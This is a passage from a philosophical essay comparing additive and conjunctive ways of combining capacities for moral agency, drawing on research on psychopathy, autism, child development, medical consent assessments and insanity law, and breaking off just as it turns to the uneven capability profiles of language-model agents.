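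In this mixture a zero halves the country's score but doesn't disqualify the country. Applied to moral agency with equal weights, the mixture gives A 0.33, the amoral specialist 0.30 and B 0.24, so it still ranks a being with no moral capacities above one with modest amounts of all of them. This is partly because multiplying five middling scores gives a very small number, so B gains almost nothing from being balanced. Averaging the ordinary average with the lowest score works better, giving B 0.43, A about 0.41 and the specialist 0.30.

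### Justifying a degree of compensation

All these designs limit compensation, but to different extents, and the choice among them needs a reason. For an index, the reason can come from its purpose. A government or a donor can ask what rate of exchange between health and income it wants to encourage, and V-Dem can openly settle for a compromise. A compromise is harder to defend for moral agency. If one philosopher thinks that A is a moral agent and another thinks it isn't, neither view implies that A should get a score of one half. Someone who finds both views equally plausible should conclude that there is a 50% chance that A is a moral agent, which is different from A being half a moral agent.

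People might try to settle the exponent by considering cases, such as how much self-governance A could lose and still be just as much of a moral agent if its reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.00. Under an equally weighted average, its self-governance could fall from 0.20 to 0.15, but under the geometric mean it could fall only to 0.19. Probably no one has intuitions precise enough to choose between these answers. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's approach would be to accept a range of exponents and assert only what holds for all of them. If every exponent from −0.5 to 1 is acceptable, A is determinately more of a moral agent than B. If the range extends to −1, neither ranks determinately above the other. Fourati's kind of summary, which averages over the whole range from −1 to 1, would give A 0.53 and B 0.46 and hide the fact that their ranking depends on the exponent.

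A more promising basis is how the capacities work together, since each step in acting for a moral reason depends on the ones before it. Suppose an agent recognises a moral reason in 90% of the situations where there is one, is moved by it in 80% of those, and acts on it in 90% of those. It then acts on moral reasons in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of cases. Multiplying is the right rule here because each percentage is a share of the cases left by the step before, so there is no exponent to choose.

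A single step may have several routes. If feeling lets the agent notice that someone is upset in 60% of cases, reasoning does so in 50%, and the two are independent, the agent misses 20% of cases (0.4 × 0.5) and notices 80%. Reasoning compensates for weak feeling here because both routes do the same job. So one route can compensate for another within the same step, but nothing compensates for a step that has no working route.

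The steps may not be independent, though, since someone who is rarely moved by a reason may also stop noticing it. A success rate also measures how reliably an agent acts on moral reasons, not whether it has the capacity to do so. Fischer and Ravizza require only weak reactivity, so a low rate at that step would be enough for them. Long-range planning isn't one of the steps, but it could still count towards a sum that grades how much we expect of an agent who has already qualified as a moral agent.

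We can test the proposal against human cases. It predicts that people with a weak route to some step are responsible to the extent that another route does the same job. It would face a serious counterexample if we had good reason to hold someone fully responsible who lacked a step altogether and had nothing in its place.

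## Human cases in which the capacities come apart

Philosophers most often cite psychopathy as the case of someone who lacks a step in acting for moral reasons. People with psychopathy tend to be manipulative and impulsive, and to feel little empathy or guilt. Clinicians usually assess the condition with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. Checklist scores fall on a continuum, with a conventional cut-off for diagnosis. Reasoning is usually intact, so the profile looks like a milder version of the amoral specialist's, with high scores on general abilities and low ones on the moral dimensions. But researchers dispute how low the moral scores are.

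### What people with psychopathy understand about morality

Much of the evidence comes from a test based on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's studies of how children think about rules. Participants consider a moral transgression, such as one child hitting another, and a conventional one, such as wearing pyjamas to school, and say whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine.

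In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do, while the psychopathic offenders responded to both kinds of transgression the same way. Several philosophers concluded that people with psychopathy don't grasp what makes moral rules moral. Sackris reports in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that Blair's article has been cited about 1,830 times.

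That is a lot to rest on a study of twenty people, and its result is odd. If the psychopathic offenders thought hitting was wrong only because of a rule, they should have said it would be fine without the rule. Instead, they said both kinds of act would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed to get out of prison sooner. But Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the answers could also mean they see every rule as a moral one.

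Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, asked 109 offenders with varying levels of psychopathy to identify which acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them. To keep offenders from calling everything wrong to look good, the researchers told them that half of the acts fit that description. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders sorted the acts, but IQ did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

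Levy replies that Blair asked offenders for their own view, whereas the new study asked what most people would think. An anthropologist could answer the second question about a community without sharing any of its moral beliefs. Offenders also knew that exactly half of the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as we would expect if offenders were working out how other people use moral words. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse.

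Other tests give similarly mixed results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy's correlation with atypical answers was 0.16 for moral decisions and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for under 3% of the variation in decisions and about 1% in reasoning. Even the larger correlation is hard to interpret as a deficit, because many of the decisions were about whether to harm one person to save several. The analysis treated willingness to do so as the atypical answer, although many moral philosophers would give it.

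In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high psychopathy scores judged physical harm much as others did, but saw causing fear as less wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The study's results suggest that psychopathy affects both people's own standards and their understanding of society's.

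Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2012 study, has since moved towards the view that psychopaths lack something important. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments on whether words such as "murder" trigger a negative reaction in prisoners in under a second, outside their conscious control. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores showed the reaction. In those with high scores it was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things that weren't moral wrongs. Sinnott-Armstrong infers that the high scorers can state moral rules without appreciating them.

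This is better evidence than verbal answers because the reaction is hard to fake. But it shows that an automatic response is missing, and a person might judge murder to be wrong without that response. Semler's careful decision-maker, who chooses well without feeling the pull of moral reasons, would presumably fail the same test.

*Philosophers On Psychopaths (2017)* argues that philosophers have misread the data when they claim that people with psychopathy are too impaired to be morally responsible. The evidence supports the view that they respond less to other people's distress, and perhaps that they understand less well why it matters. It does not show that most people with the diagnosis completely lack any of the relevant capacities. The diagnosis alone is therefore not enough to exempt them all from moral responsibility under a conjunctive model. These cases also don't prove that reasoning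 can make up for a missing moral sense, as an additive model would allow.

### Whether blame still makes sense

Levy thinks that many people with psychopathy deserve much less blame than other offenders, even if they know the rules. In his view, how much blame an act deserves depends partly on what the agent intended and which considerations the agent took to be relevant. Someone who can't see distress as a moral reason doesn't set aside a serious moral reason when they knowingly cause terrible distress, as another offender would.

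Levy asks us to imagine a person with psychopathy in a slave-owning society who breaks the local rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. We wouldn't blame him, since those rules aren't genuinely moral. But if he then breaks a rule against hurting people, from his point of view he is doing the same thing, ignoring a rule that other people care about and he doesn't.

Levy also argues that some people with psychopathy have trouble imagining themselves in the past or future. One prisoner told interviewers that he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these jobs. Killing a person is especially bad because it ends their plans, and Levy thinks an agent who barely has plans may not understand what he is taking away. If so, planning matters to moral agency indirectly, by helping an agent recognise what others stand to lose.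 This inference is weak, because a man who plans his own life badly can still see that his neighbour is saving for a house. Levy limits the argument to people who have trouble imagining their own past or future, and holds that their responsibility is reduced by degrees, perhaps to zero in some cases.

In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) defends blaming psychopaths. He is replying to Nelkin, who argues that they are not blameworthy because they can't see other people's interests as reasons. Both discuss an idealised psychopath, a generally rational person who is unable to see someone's pain as a reason not to hurt them. This avoids the disputes over the data, but their conclusions apply to actual people only as far as the description fits them.

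Talbert imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to get something they want, without considering whether it is justified. One could have recognised that it was wrong, and the other, a psychopath, could not. Talbert doesn't think the first person's unused ability should decide whether you may resent them, since both knew they would hurt you and both treated your pain as no reason to stop.

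Nelkin answers that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting them. She uses Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge that a person would be tasty but can't make more complicated judgments about what to do. Being eaten by Psychlops would be awful, but it wouldn't be an insult. Talbert replies that psychopaths are much more like us than Psychlops is, since they live among other people, weigh reasons, and can oppose someone's interests precisely because those interests are hers.

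Neither side relies on the additive model. Talbert thinks that blame never required the missing moral ability, so his list of conditions is shorter than Nelkin's or Levy's. He does not claim that good general reasoning makes up for the lack of that ability. His argument explains why a victim's resentment is understandable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the demand that the psychopath should have seen her pain as a reason, because he could not have done so. Even if Talbert is right about blame, his psychopath can't act for moral reasons, so he isn't a moral agent in the full sense.

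### Autism and other routes to moral concern

Philosophers often compare psychopathy with autism, a developmental condition that affects how people communicate, socialise and respond to change. The comparison has sometimes been careless, and autism has no special connection with cruelty or indifference. Philosophers became interested in the comparison because psychologists had described autistic people as having reduced cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling. If moral agency required every kind of empathy, autistic people might seem not to qualify as moral agents.

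In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that people who have difficulty reading others can still be moral agents. Drawing partly on autistic people's own accounts, she described adults who find it hard to read others at a glance but care a great deal about treating them properly. They may ask directly what someone needs, or work it out from what they know. Kennett concluded that the core of moral agency is a concern to act on the right reasons, a view close to Kant's. On her account, people with psychopathy may read others quite easily but lack that concern.

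In her 2008 essay *Varieties of Moral Agency*, Victoria McGeer accepted that autistic people can be moral agents without typical empathy, but she doubted that respect for reasons could make someone a moral agent without some underlying feeling. She proposed that moral concern grows from several sources, including compassion for others, an interest in social standing and roles, and a desire for order and for one's place in it. She suggested that the desire for order is especially strong in many autistic people and can lead them to care about rules that apply to everyone alike.

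Kennett's proposal better explains why this counts as moral agency. A love of order could make someone insist on a punctual timetable as firmly as on fair treatment, so it is a moral concern only when directed at how people ought to be treated. Neither proposal should be taken as a general theory of autistic morality, because autistic people differ from one another at least as much as other people do, and many have plenty of ordinary compassion.

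Critics have also long disputed the idea of an empathy deficit. In a 2012 article, *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton described a "double empathy problem". He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each is failing to read the other, so it makes little sense to place the whole problem in one of them. In a 2025 study by Catherine Crompton and colleagues, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, 311 people passed a story along in chains. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups all passed on about the same amount of it. This counts against the idea that autistic people communicate less well, although the study measured how much information people passed on, not how well they read emotions.

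Some apparent differences in empathy between autistic and non-autistic people may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism* (2010), Geoffrey Bird and colleagues reported that weaker brain responses to another person's pain were associated with alexithymia but not with autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it, and some non-autistic people do.

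In a 1996 study, Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional test. They distinguished moral from conventional violations whether or not they could pass standard tests of understanding what other people believe. This is further reason to doubt that a person needs typical cognitive empathy to grasp that hurting someone is wrong.

These cases show that moral agency doesn't require typical, effortless mind-reading. Someone who asks a friend and learns that she is upset has learned the same thing as someone who saw it in her face. The cases therefore don't show that people can be moral agents while missing a necessary capacity.

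### Doing the same job by another route

We can use two invented people to distinguish this kind of substitution from compensation. Both score 0.90 on general reasoning. The first scores 0.20 on reading feelings at a glance and 0.90 on caring about what she finds. The second has those two scores reversed.

| | Reasoning | Reading feelings at a glance | Caring about others' feelings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
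| First person | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Second person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

An equally weighted sum gives both people the same result, as does any power mean, because these methods treat the dimensions alike and the two people have the same three scores in a different order. A floor of 0.35 on every dimension would exclude both. Yet the first person can use her reasoning to find out how others feel and then act on it, whereas the second already knows how they feel, and more reasoning won't make her care.

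The mistake is to list "reading feelings at a glance" as a requirement, since it is only one way of noticing that someone is upset. If we replace it with noticing how others feel, by any route, the first person scores well. If she notices 20% of cases at a glance and would independently work out 75% by reasoning or asking, she notices 80% overall. She then meets every minimum, while the second person still falls short on caring.

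The conjunctive model therefore allows different ways of meeting a requirement, provided that each minimum requirement applies to a function and not to the usual way of performing it. Strength in one function still can't make up for failure in another. A man who can't hear may follow a conversation well by reading lips, but perfect hearing wouldn't be enough for him to follow one in a language he doesn't know.

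We still need independent evidence that a substitute works. Without it, we could count any apparent case of compensation as another route. Asking a friend how she feels, for example, may fail in a noisy crowd, and it doesn't work with someone who can't answer.

A substitute must also lead the agent to the right reason. Levy allows that people with psychopathy may learn which acts count as wrong by watching how others use moral words, but he questions whether this is moral knowledge or only knowledge about morality. They may have learned only to predict people's reactions, like the clever reasoner who avoids condemned acts to stay out of trouble.

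This requirement can also support holding someone with psychopathy responsible for some acts. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols argue that a person who can't appreciate reasons based on suffering might still grasp some moral norms in a different way, since not all of morality concerns suffering. If he sincerely regarded breaking promises as unfair, he would be responding to a moral reason, and we could hold him responsible for breaking a promise. Whether he was fully responsible for violence would be a separate question.

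### Childhood

Young children provide a different test because their capacities are all still developing. The hypothetical child who scores 0.30 on every dimension gets 0.30 on every power mean, from the ordinary average to the lowest score. Her case therefore can't help us choose an exponent, although these rules disagree sharply about uneven profiles. The rules can still classify her differently if their cut-offs differ. As her scores rise together, she reaches a floor of 0.35 long before she reaches an average of 0.60. With those numbers, the additive model admits balanced beings later than the floor rule does, despite its reputation for leniency.

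Real children's capacities are less balanced than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most children distinguish moral from conventional transgressions by their fourth birthday. Sackris describes a five-year-old from Turiel's research who said that hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it harms other children. But he thought being naked on a warm day would be fine if the rules permitted it. He plainly understood something about morality, although nobody would hold him fully responsible if he hit his brother.

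A five-year-old has basic moral concepts, and he falls short of moral agency mostly because he lacks the other capacities it requires. He can say that hitting is wrong and then hit someone in a temper a minute later, and he has only a rough idea of how serious or lasting a harm can be. So passing a test of moral concepts at four doesn't make a child a moral agent. Likewise, an adult's correct answers in the psychopathy studies don't show that she has the other capacities.

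A child prodigy is a better test of compensation. Imagine a seven-year-old who does university mathematics but is otherwise like her classmates. If reasoning could make up for immature self-control, we should blame her more than the others when she loses her temper and breaks someone's toy, but most of us wouldn't. We might expect more of her where her reasoning helps, such as in foreseeing that a complicated prank will hurt someone. That fits a view on which reasoning matters to responsibility because of what it enables a person to do.

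### Different kinds of responsibility

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one correct combination, because there is more than one kind of responsibility. In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values or what she is like. She is accountable for it if others can fairly demand that she behave differently and blame her when she doesn't. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker added a third kind, answerability, which concerns the judgment behind an act.

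| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | Capacity it needs | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The agent's character | Having cares and commitments that guide what one does | Admiration or disdain |
| Answerability | The agent's judgment | Weighing the reasons for one option against those for another | Approval or criticism |
| Accountability | The agent's regard for others | Taking other people's interests and feelings seriously | Gratitude or anger |

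The three don't always occur together. Watson holds that a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, because it comes from reflective choices, but that he isn't accountable for it, because he can't take part in mutual moral demands. Talbert thinks attributability is enough for accountability, while Nelkin denies that psychopaths are responsible in either sense. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees with Watson about psychopaths.

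Shoemaker's 2009 article *Responsibility and Disability* contrasts psychopathy with mild intellectual disability. Adults with a mild intellectual disability may find complicated reasoning difficult, but people who know them generally treat them as able to wrong others and be wronged. Shoemaker attributes this to their capacity for empathy. They may be less answerable for a decision that required weighing many considerations, but still accountable for being unkind to a friend. An additive score would hide this difference because it combines their reasoning and empathy into one total, even though empathy is the capacity that matters for the friend's complaint.

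Separating the kinds of responsibility also helps with borderline cases. We can describe a person with psychopathy as callous, or decide that anger at him is pointless, without first deciding whether he is "really" responsible, because each judgment has its own conditions. Daniel Tigard has applied the same approach to artificial systems.

Separating responsibility into three kinds creates a problem when people have to make a single decision. Suppose a sports club is considering whether to expel a member who has been cheating others out of money and who, because of psychopathy, seems unable to see why it matters to them. Expulsion would be reasonable as a response to what he is like and as protection for everyone else. But it would be harsher than he deserves if it also expresses the blame that only an accountable person has earned. The members must either expel him or not, and the distinction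 doesn't settle which kind of responsibility should decide.

One solution is to match the kind of responsibility to the purpose of the decision. Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, argues that criminal punishment depends on accountability, and so favours secure confinement under something like the insanity defence for people with psychopathy. This works well when a decision has one main purpose. But expelling someone from a club both protects the members and condemns the person expelled, so the members have to decide which purpose matters more or adopt a rule for combining the kinds of responsibility. Requiring attributability, answerability and accountability before expelling anyone would be a conjunctive rule, while letting strong evidence of bad character outweigh weak accountability would allow compensation.

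## How medicine and criminal law combine capacities

Doctors and courts often have to make yes-or-no decisions that depend on several capacities. A doctor may have to decide whether a confused patient can refuse an operation, and a jury whether to convict a defendant with a psychotic illness.

### Four abilities for consent to treatment

Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot who refuses the below-the-knee amputation her surgeons recommend. She says that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years is worried because she has become more confused over the past year and now seems depressed. If she is not competent, someone else will have to decide for her.

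An influential model, which Appelbaum developed with the psychologist Thomas Grisso, bases competence on four abilities:

- *Expressing a choice* is saying which option one wants. A patient who keeps changing her mind because of an illness may lack this ability.
- *Understanding* is grasping what the doctor has explained about the illness, the treatment and the alternatives. Doctors check it by asking the patient to repeat the information in her own words.
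- *Appreciation* is recognising that this information applies to oneself. A patient who can describe schizophrenia accurately, but denies having it despite clear symptoms, understands the diagnosis without appreciating it.
- *Reasoning* is comparing the options in a logical way. It concerns how the patient reached her choice and not whether the choice is sensible, because patients have a right to make unreasonable choices.

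This is a conjunctive model. In *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) explain that a patient who falls short on any one ability may count as unable to decide, although some US states leave appreciation and reasoning off the list. In Appelbaum's view, the woman with the gangrenous foot is competent if she has all four abilities, even if she is depressed. He would expect her to show them at a relatively high level, because refusing treatment will probably kill her.

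Considering the abilities separately also seems to make doctors more consistent. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and judged who was competent. Their agreement had a kappa score of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.46 when physicians had specific legal standards to apply.

### An interview with no total score

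The most widely used instrument for these assessments is the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer awards up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The method gives no total score and no cut-off for competence (Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2021, *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*). The evaluator has to weigh the four results together with other clinical information.

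Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, explain the lack of a total by saying that separate scores allow a more differentiated assessment. A stronger reason, from the four-abilities model, is that a serious deficit in one ability can be enough for a patient to lack capacity. A patient convinced that his doctors invented his illness might score full marks on understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice but zero on appreciation, for a total of 16 out of 20. Another might score 4, 3, 5 and 2, for a total of 14, with no serious deficit. A total would rank the deluded patient higher, although he reasons from the false belief that he is healthy.

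A total score would also weight the abilities by accident. Reasoning would count four times as much as expressing a choice only because the interview has more questions about it. Someone who couldn't express any choice could still score 18 out of 20.

Real scores are often uneven too. Kato and colleagues interviewed 76 people with Alzheimer's disease who were about to start taking a drug for it. On average, they scored 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the drug's benefits and risks. Most could say clearly what they wanted but did not understand well what it involved.

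Researchers sometimes add the scores up. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children’s Competence to Consent* used a total to check whether different raters gave similar marks. This is reasonable because the total doesn't decide whether any child is competent. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that other researchers have proposed cut-offs, though the interview's manual sets none.

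### What requiring every ability does to the numbers

The interview grew out of the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which shows how many more people fail when a rule requires every ability. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They also tested 249 people from the community without these illnesses, matched to the patients by age, sex, race and social background.

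Researchers measured understanding by describing a disorder and its treatment one paragraph at a time and asking participants to paraphrase each part. They measured reasoning by asking participants to recommend a treatment for an imaginary patient, explain why, and solve short problems about probabilities and comparisons. They measured appreciation by asking patients how much they agreed with statements about whether they were ill and whether treatment might help. The community group skipped these statements because its members had no illness to acknowledge.

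Grisso and Appelbaum counted a score as impaired if it was unusually low. For understanding and reasoning, they set the cut-offs so that fewer than 5% of any community group would score below them. The table shows the percentage of each group with an impaired score.

| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 52 |
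| Depression | 5.4 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 24 |
| Heart disease | 7.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Community | 2.4 | 2.0 | not tested | 4 |

(The heart disease figures don't quite fit together, because 7.3% and 2.4% can't add up to 12%.)

About a quarter of the patients with schizophrenia scored as impaired on any given measure, but half scored as impaired on at least one. A rule that required all three abilities at these cut-offs would therefore exclude about twice as many of them as a rule that required only one particular ability.

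The increase is large because the deficits mostly occurred in different people. If the same patients had failed every test, requiring all three abilities would have excluded only 28%. If the deficits had been independent, it would have excluded about 58%, which is close to the actual 52%.

The figures also limit how many patients failed more than one test. The three percentages for schizophrenia add up to 74.6, but only 52% of the patients failed any test. The extra 22.6 points come from counting some patients more than once, so at most about 23% of the patients failed two or more tests, at most about 11% failed all three, and at least 29% failed exactly one.

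The conjunctive and additive models can disagree about patients who fail some tests but pass others. This pattern is more extreme in depression. Hindmarch and colleagues report that 5 patients had impaired understanding, 7 had impaired reasoning and 11 had impaired appreciation. In total, 22 different patients had at least one impairment, so almost all of them had failed only one test.

*Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, a separate analysis of the study, tested an earlier suggestion that the legal standards can be ranked from lenient to strict. If they could, anyone who passed the strictest test would pass the others, and requiring all of them would exclude no more patients than requiring the strictest alone. The data did not support this ranking. Different patients failed different tests, so an assessor has to check each ability that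 the law requires.

These percentages are not rates of legal incompetence. Grisso and Appelbaum warn that a judge might find many low scorers competent after considering their particular illness, treatment and risks. But the study probably underestimates serious deficits, because doctors asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed patients.

Some low scores also reflected how the researchers presented the information. Patients with schizophrenia averaged 4.7 out of 10 for understanding when they heard everything at once, and 6.2 when they then heard it again in parts. Appelbaum advises treating causes of confusion such as fever or sedation and, where possible, assessing a patient at least twice before concluding that she lacks competence. A single test on a bad day can wrongly exclude people who meet the minimum standard.

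### Insanity as a logical rule

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten killed the British prime minister's private secretary while suffering from delusions of persecution, and a jury acquitted him. The House of Lords then asked the judges to state the law on insanity. Their answer, known as the M'Naghten rule, excuses a defendant whose "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" kept him from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong.

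If D means that the defendant had such a disorder, N that he knew the nature of his act, and W that he knew it was wrong, the rule is:

Excused if D and (not N or not W)

If lacking either kind of knowledge excuses a person, then responsibility requires both. The rule for responsibility is therefore conjunctive, even though the excuse is worded with an "or".

The insanity defence requires that the incapacity come from a mental disorder, whereas on the conjunctive model of moral agency a missing capacity disqualifies a being whatever the cause. A man who grew up in a violent gang and never learned that robbery was wrong would have no insanity defence, because his ignorance doesn't come from a mental disorder.

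The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, has a broader test in section 4.01. A defendant is not responsible if, because of a mental disease or defect, he lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to make his conduct conform to the law. (States can choose to refer to criminality instead of wrongfulness.) If A stands for the capacity to appreciate wrongfulness and C for the capacity to control one's conduct, this becomes:

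Excused if D and (not A or not C)

The Code kept the "or" but changed the two conditions it joins. It added control and replaced knowing with appreciating, which suggests more than being able to repeat a rule. The phrase "substantial capacity" means a defendant doesn't have to show a complete absence of either capacity.

### Changes to the list of conditions

The Code's next paragraph says that "mental disease or defect" doesn't include an abnormality shown only by repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Without this exclusion, a long criminal record could serve as the only evidence of an illness that excused the latest crime. The exclusion narrows D without changing the rest of the formula. It also makes the defence harder to use for psychopathy, although lawyers can argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a diagnosis based partly on other symptoms.

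Most federal courts had adopted the Code's test by 1982, when a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress responded with the Insanity Defense Reform Act of 1984, under which being unable to control one's conduct was no longer a ground for the defense in federal court. The Act also required defendants to prove that a severe mental disorder had left them unable to appreciate what they were doing or that it was wrong.

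One reason for dropping control was that it is hard to measure. In 1982 the American Psychiatric Association argued that psychiatrists could not reliably tell an irresistible impulse from one the defendant didn't resist. This is a good reason not to ask juries about control, but it doesn't show that someone who could not control his conduct deserves blame for it.

Under a law Kansas adopted in the 1990s, a mental disorder leads to acquittal only if the defendant didn't form the intent that the crime requires. James Kahler, who had killed four members of his family, argued that the Constitution required the state to excuse people who could not tell right from wrong. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the US Supreme Court rejected his argument six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that states had never settled on a single version of the insanity defence, and that the choice should be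 left to them.

In his dissent, Justice Breyer compared two men with delusions caused by mental illness. One thinks the person he is shooting is a dog, and the other thinks a dog has ordered him to shoot a person. The table adds a third defendant, who lacks control, and gives the verdict for each on a murder charge, assuming that "wrong" means morally wrong and that each has a severe disorder.

| Defendant | M'Naghten rule, and federal law since 1984 | Model Penal Code | Kansas |
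|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the victim is a dog | Acquitted | Acquitted | Acquitted |
| Thinks killing the victim is right because a dog ordered it | Acquitted | Acquitted | Convicted |
| Knows the killing is wrong but can't stop himself | Convicted | Acquitted | Convicted |

In Kansas, a man who shoots someone because mental illness makes him think he is shooting a dog is acquitted, since he didn't intend to kill a person. A man who kills someone because he believes a dog ordered him to is guilty, since he did intend it. Under the Model Penal Code, both men have an excuse, as does a man whose mental illness leaves him unable to stop himself. More people are convicted when the law requires fewer capacities for guilt, which is what we should expect if responsibility requires every capacity on the list.

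Some items are redundant, though. Someone who doesn't know what he is doing can't know that it is wrong, so the M'Naghten rule would excuse the same people without its first part. Arizona dropped that part, and the Supreme Court upheld its law in *Clark v. Arizona* (2006) partly for this reason. Kansas instead dropped the part about knowing that the act is wrong, which does change who is excused. Semler's conditions overlap in the same way as the two parts of the M'Naghten rule, since moral understanding requires moral concepts.

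### Mitigation by degrees

Sentencing can reflect how impaired a defendant was, whereas a verdict is yes or no. The federal death-penalty statute requires jurors to consider whether the defendant's capacity to appreciate the wrongfulness of his conduct, or to conform it to the law, was significantly impaired, even if the impairment was not severe enough for a defence. Control over one's conduct therefore still matters in sentencing, although Congress removed it from the insanity test. Kansas also lets defendants raise mental illness at sentencing.

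In English law, diminished responsibility is a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. It applies if a medical condition substantially impaired the defendant's ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgment or control himself, and the impairment explains the killing. Impairment of any one of these abilities is enough, so the rule has the same form as the insanity defence, but the impairment can be less severe.

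In sentencing, partial impairments can add up. Suppose that the floor for responsibility is 0.35 on both appreciation and control. One offender scores 0.40 on both, and another scores 0.40 on control and 0.90 on appreciation. Both are responsible, and each has a smallest margin of 0.05 above the floor. A judge could reasonably give the first a shorter sentence because he was impaired in two ways. That is closer to grading blame by the average margin (0.05 for the first offender, 0.30 for the second) than by the smallest. However, no statute prescribes such a formula, and judges and jurors weigh impairment against other things, such as the cruelty of the crime.

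A criminal sentence is also a poor measure of how much of a moral agent someone is. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), a death-penalty case, the US Supreme Court recognised that evidence of intellectual disability could make a defendant seem both less blameworthy and more dangerous. The same weakness in self-control might therefore shorten one offender's sentence and lengthen another's.

### From legal tests to moral agency

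Doctors and courts both use conjunctive rules, but these support the conjunctive model less than they seem to, because each rule serves a practical purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* links the medical concept to informed consent, which created a need to distinguish patients who could make their own decisions from those who couldn't. How many abilities to require, and how much of each, depends partly on how a society balances a patient's freedom against her safety. Appelbaum says only people at the very bottom of the range should count as incompetent, which is a judgment about when to override someone's choice.

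The insanity defence also varies by jurisdiction. A man who commits a crime in obedience to an imaginary dog may have a defence in another state but not in Kansas, though his capacity for moral reasoning is the same in both. The test also concerns his state of mind at the time of the crime, so someone who was psychotic then may have been a moral agent the week before and may be one again after treatment.

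The lists are tailored to particular tasks. A person with psychopathy might have all four abilities needed for consent, because weighing an operation's risks to oneself doesn't require caring about anyone else. A man who can't follow an explanation of heart surgery may still know that he shouldn't steal from his sister.

According to Hindmarch and colleagues, the philosopher Carl Elliott argues that patients are competent only if they can be held accountable for their choices, which would bring the medical test closer to responsibility. He thinks a severely depressed person may understand and appreciate the risks of a research study but not care what happens to her, in which case her consent isn't fully her own. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that appreciation may be broad enough to include this minimal concern for oneself, and that low self-esteem, which is common, doesn't make people incompetent.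 Both sides treat every ability on the list as necessary but disagree about whether concern for oneself is a separate ability.

Medicine and criminal law both treat a single deficit as decisive, though a patient who fails one condition loses the right to decide, while a defendant who fails one is spared punishment. Caution alone doesn't explain this similarity, because caution about overriding patients would favour a short list of conditions and caution about punishing people unfairly would favour a long one. A better explanation is that choosing a treatment and obeying the law each require several steps, as does acting for a moral reason. The similarity is therefore some evidence that moral agency also requires every part.

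## The uneven profile of current language-model agents

Language-model agents have an *uneven profile*, meaning they score very high on some dimensions of agency and very low on others. Writers on AI often call such profiles "jagged". By contrast, a patient or defendant who lacks one ability usually has the others at an ordinary human level.

No single test covers all five dimensions, so the evidence comes from separate tests of different models. Much of it comes from the companies that sell those models. Together, the results describe a typical agent of 2026 rather than any particular one.

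### Reasoning, planning and efficacy

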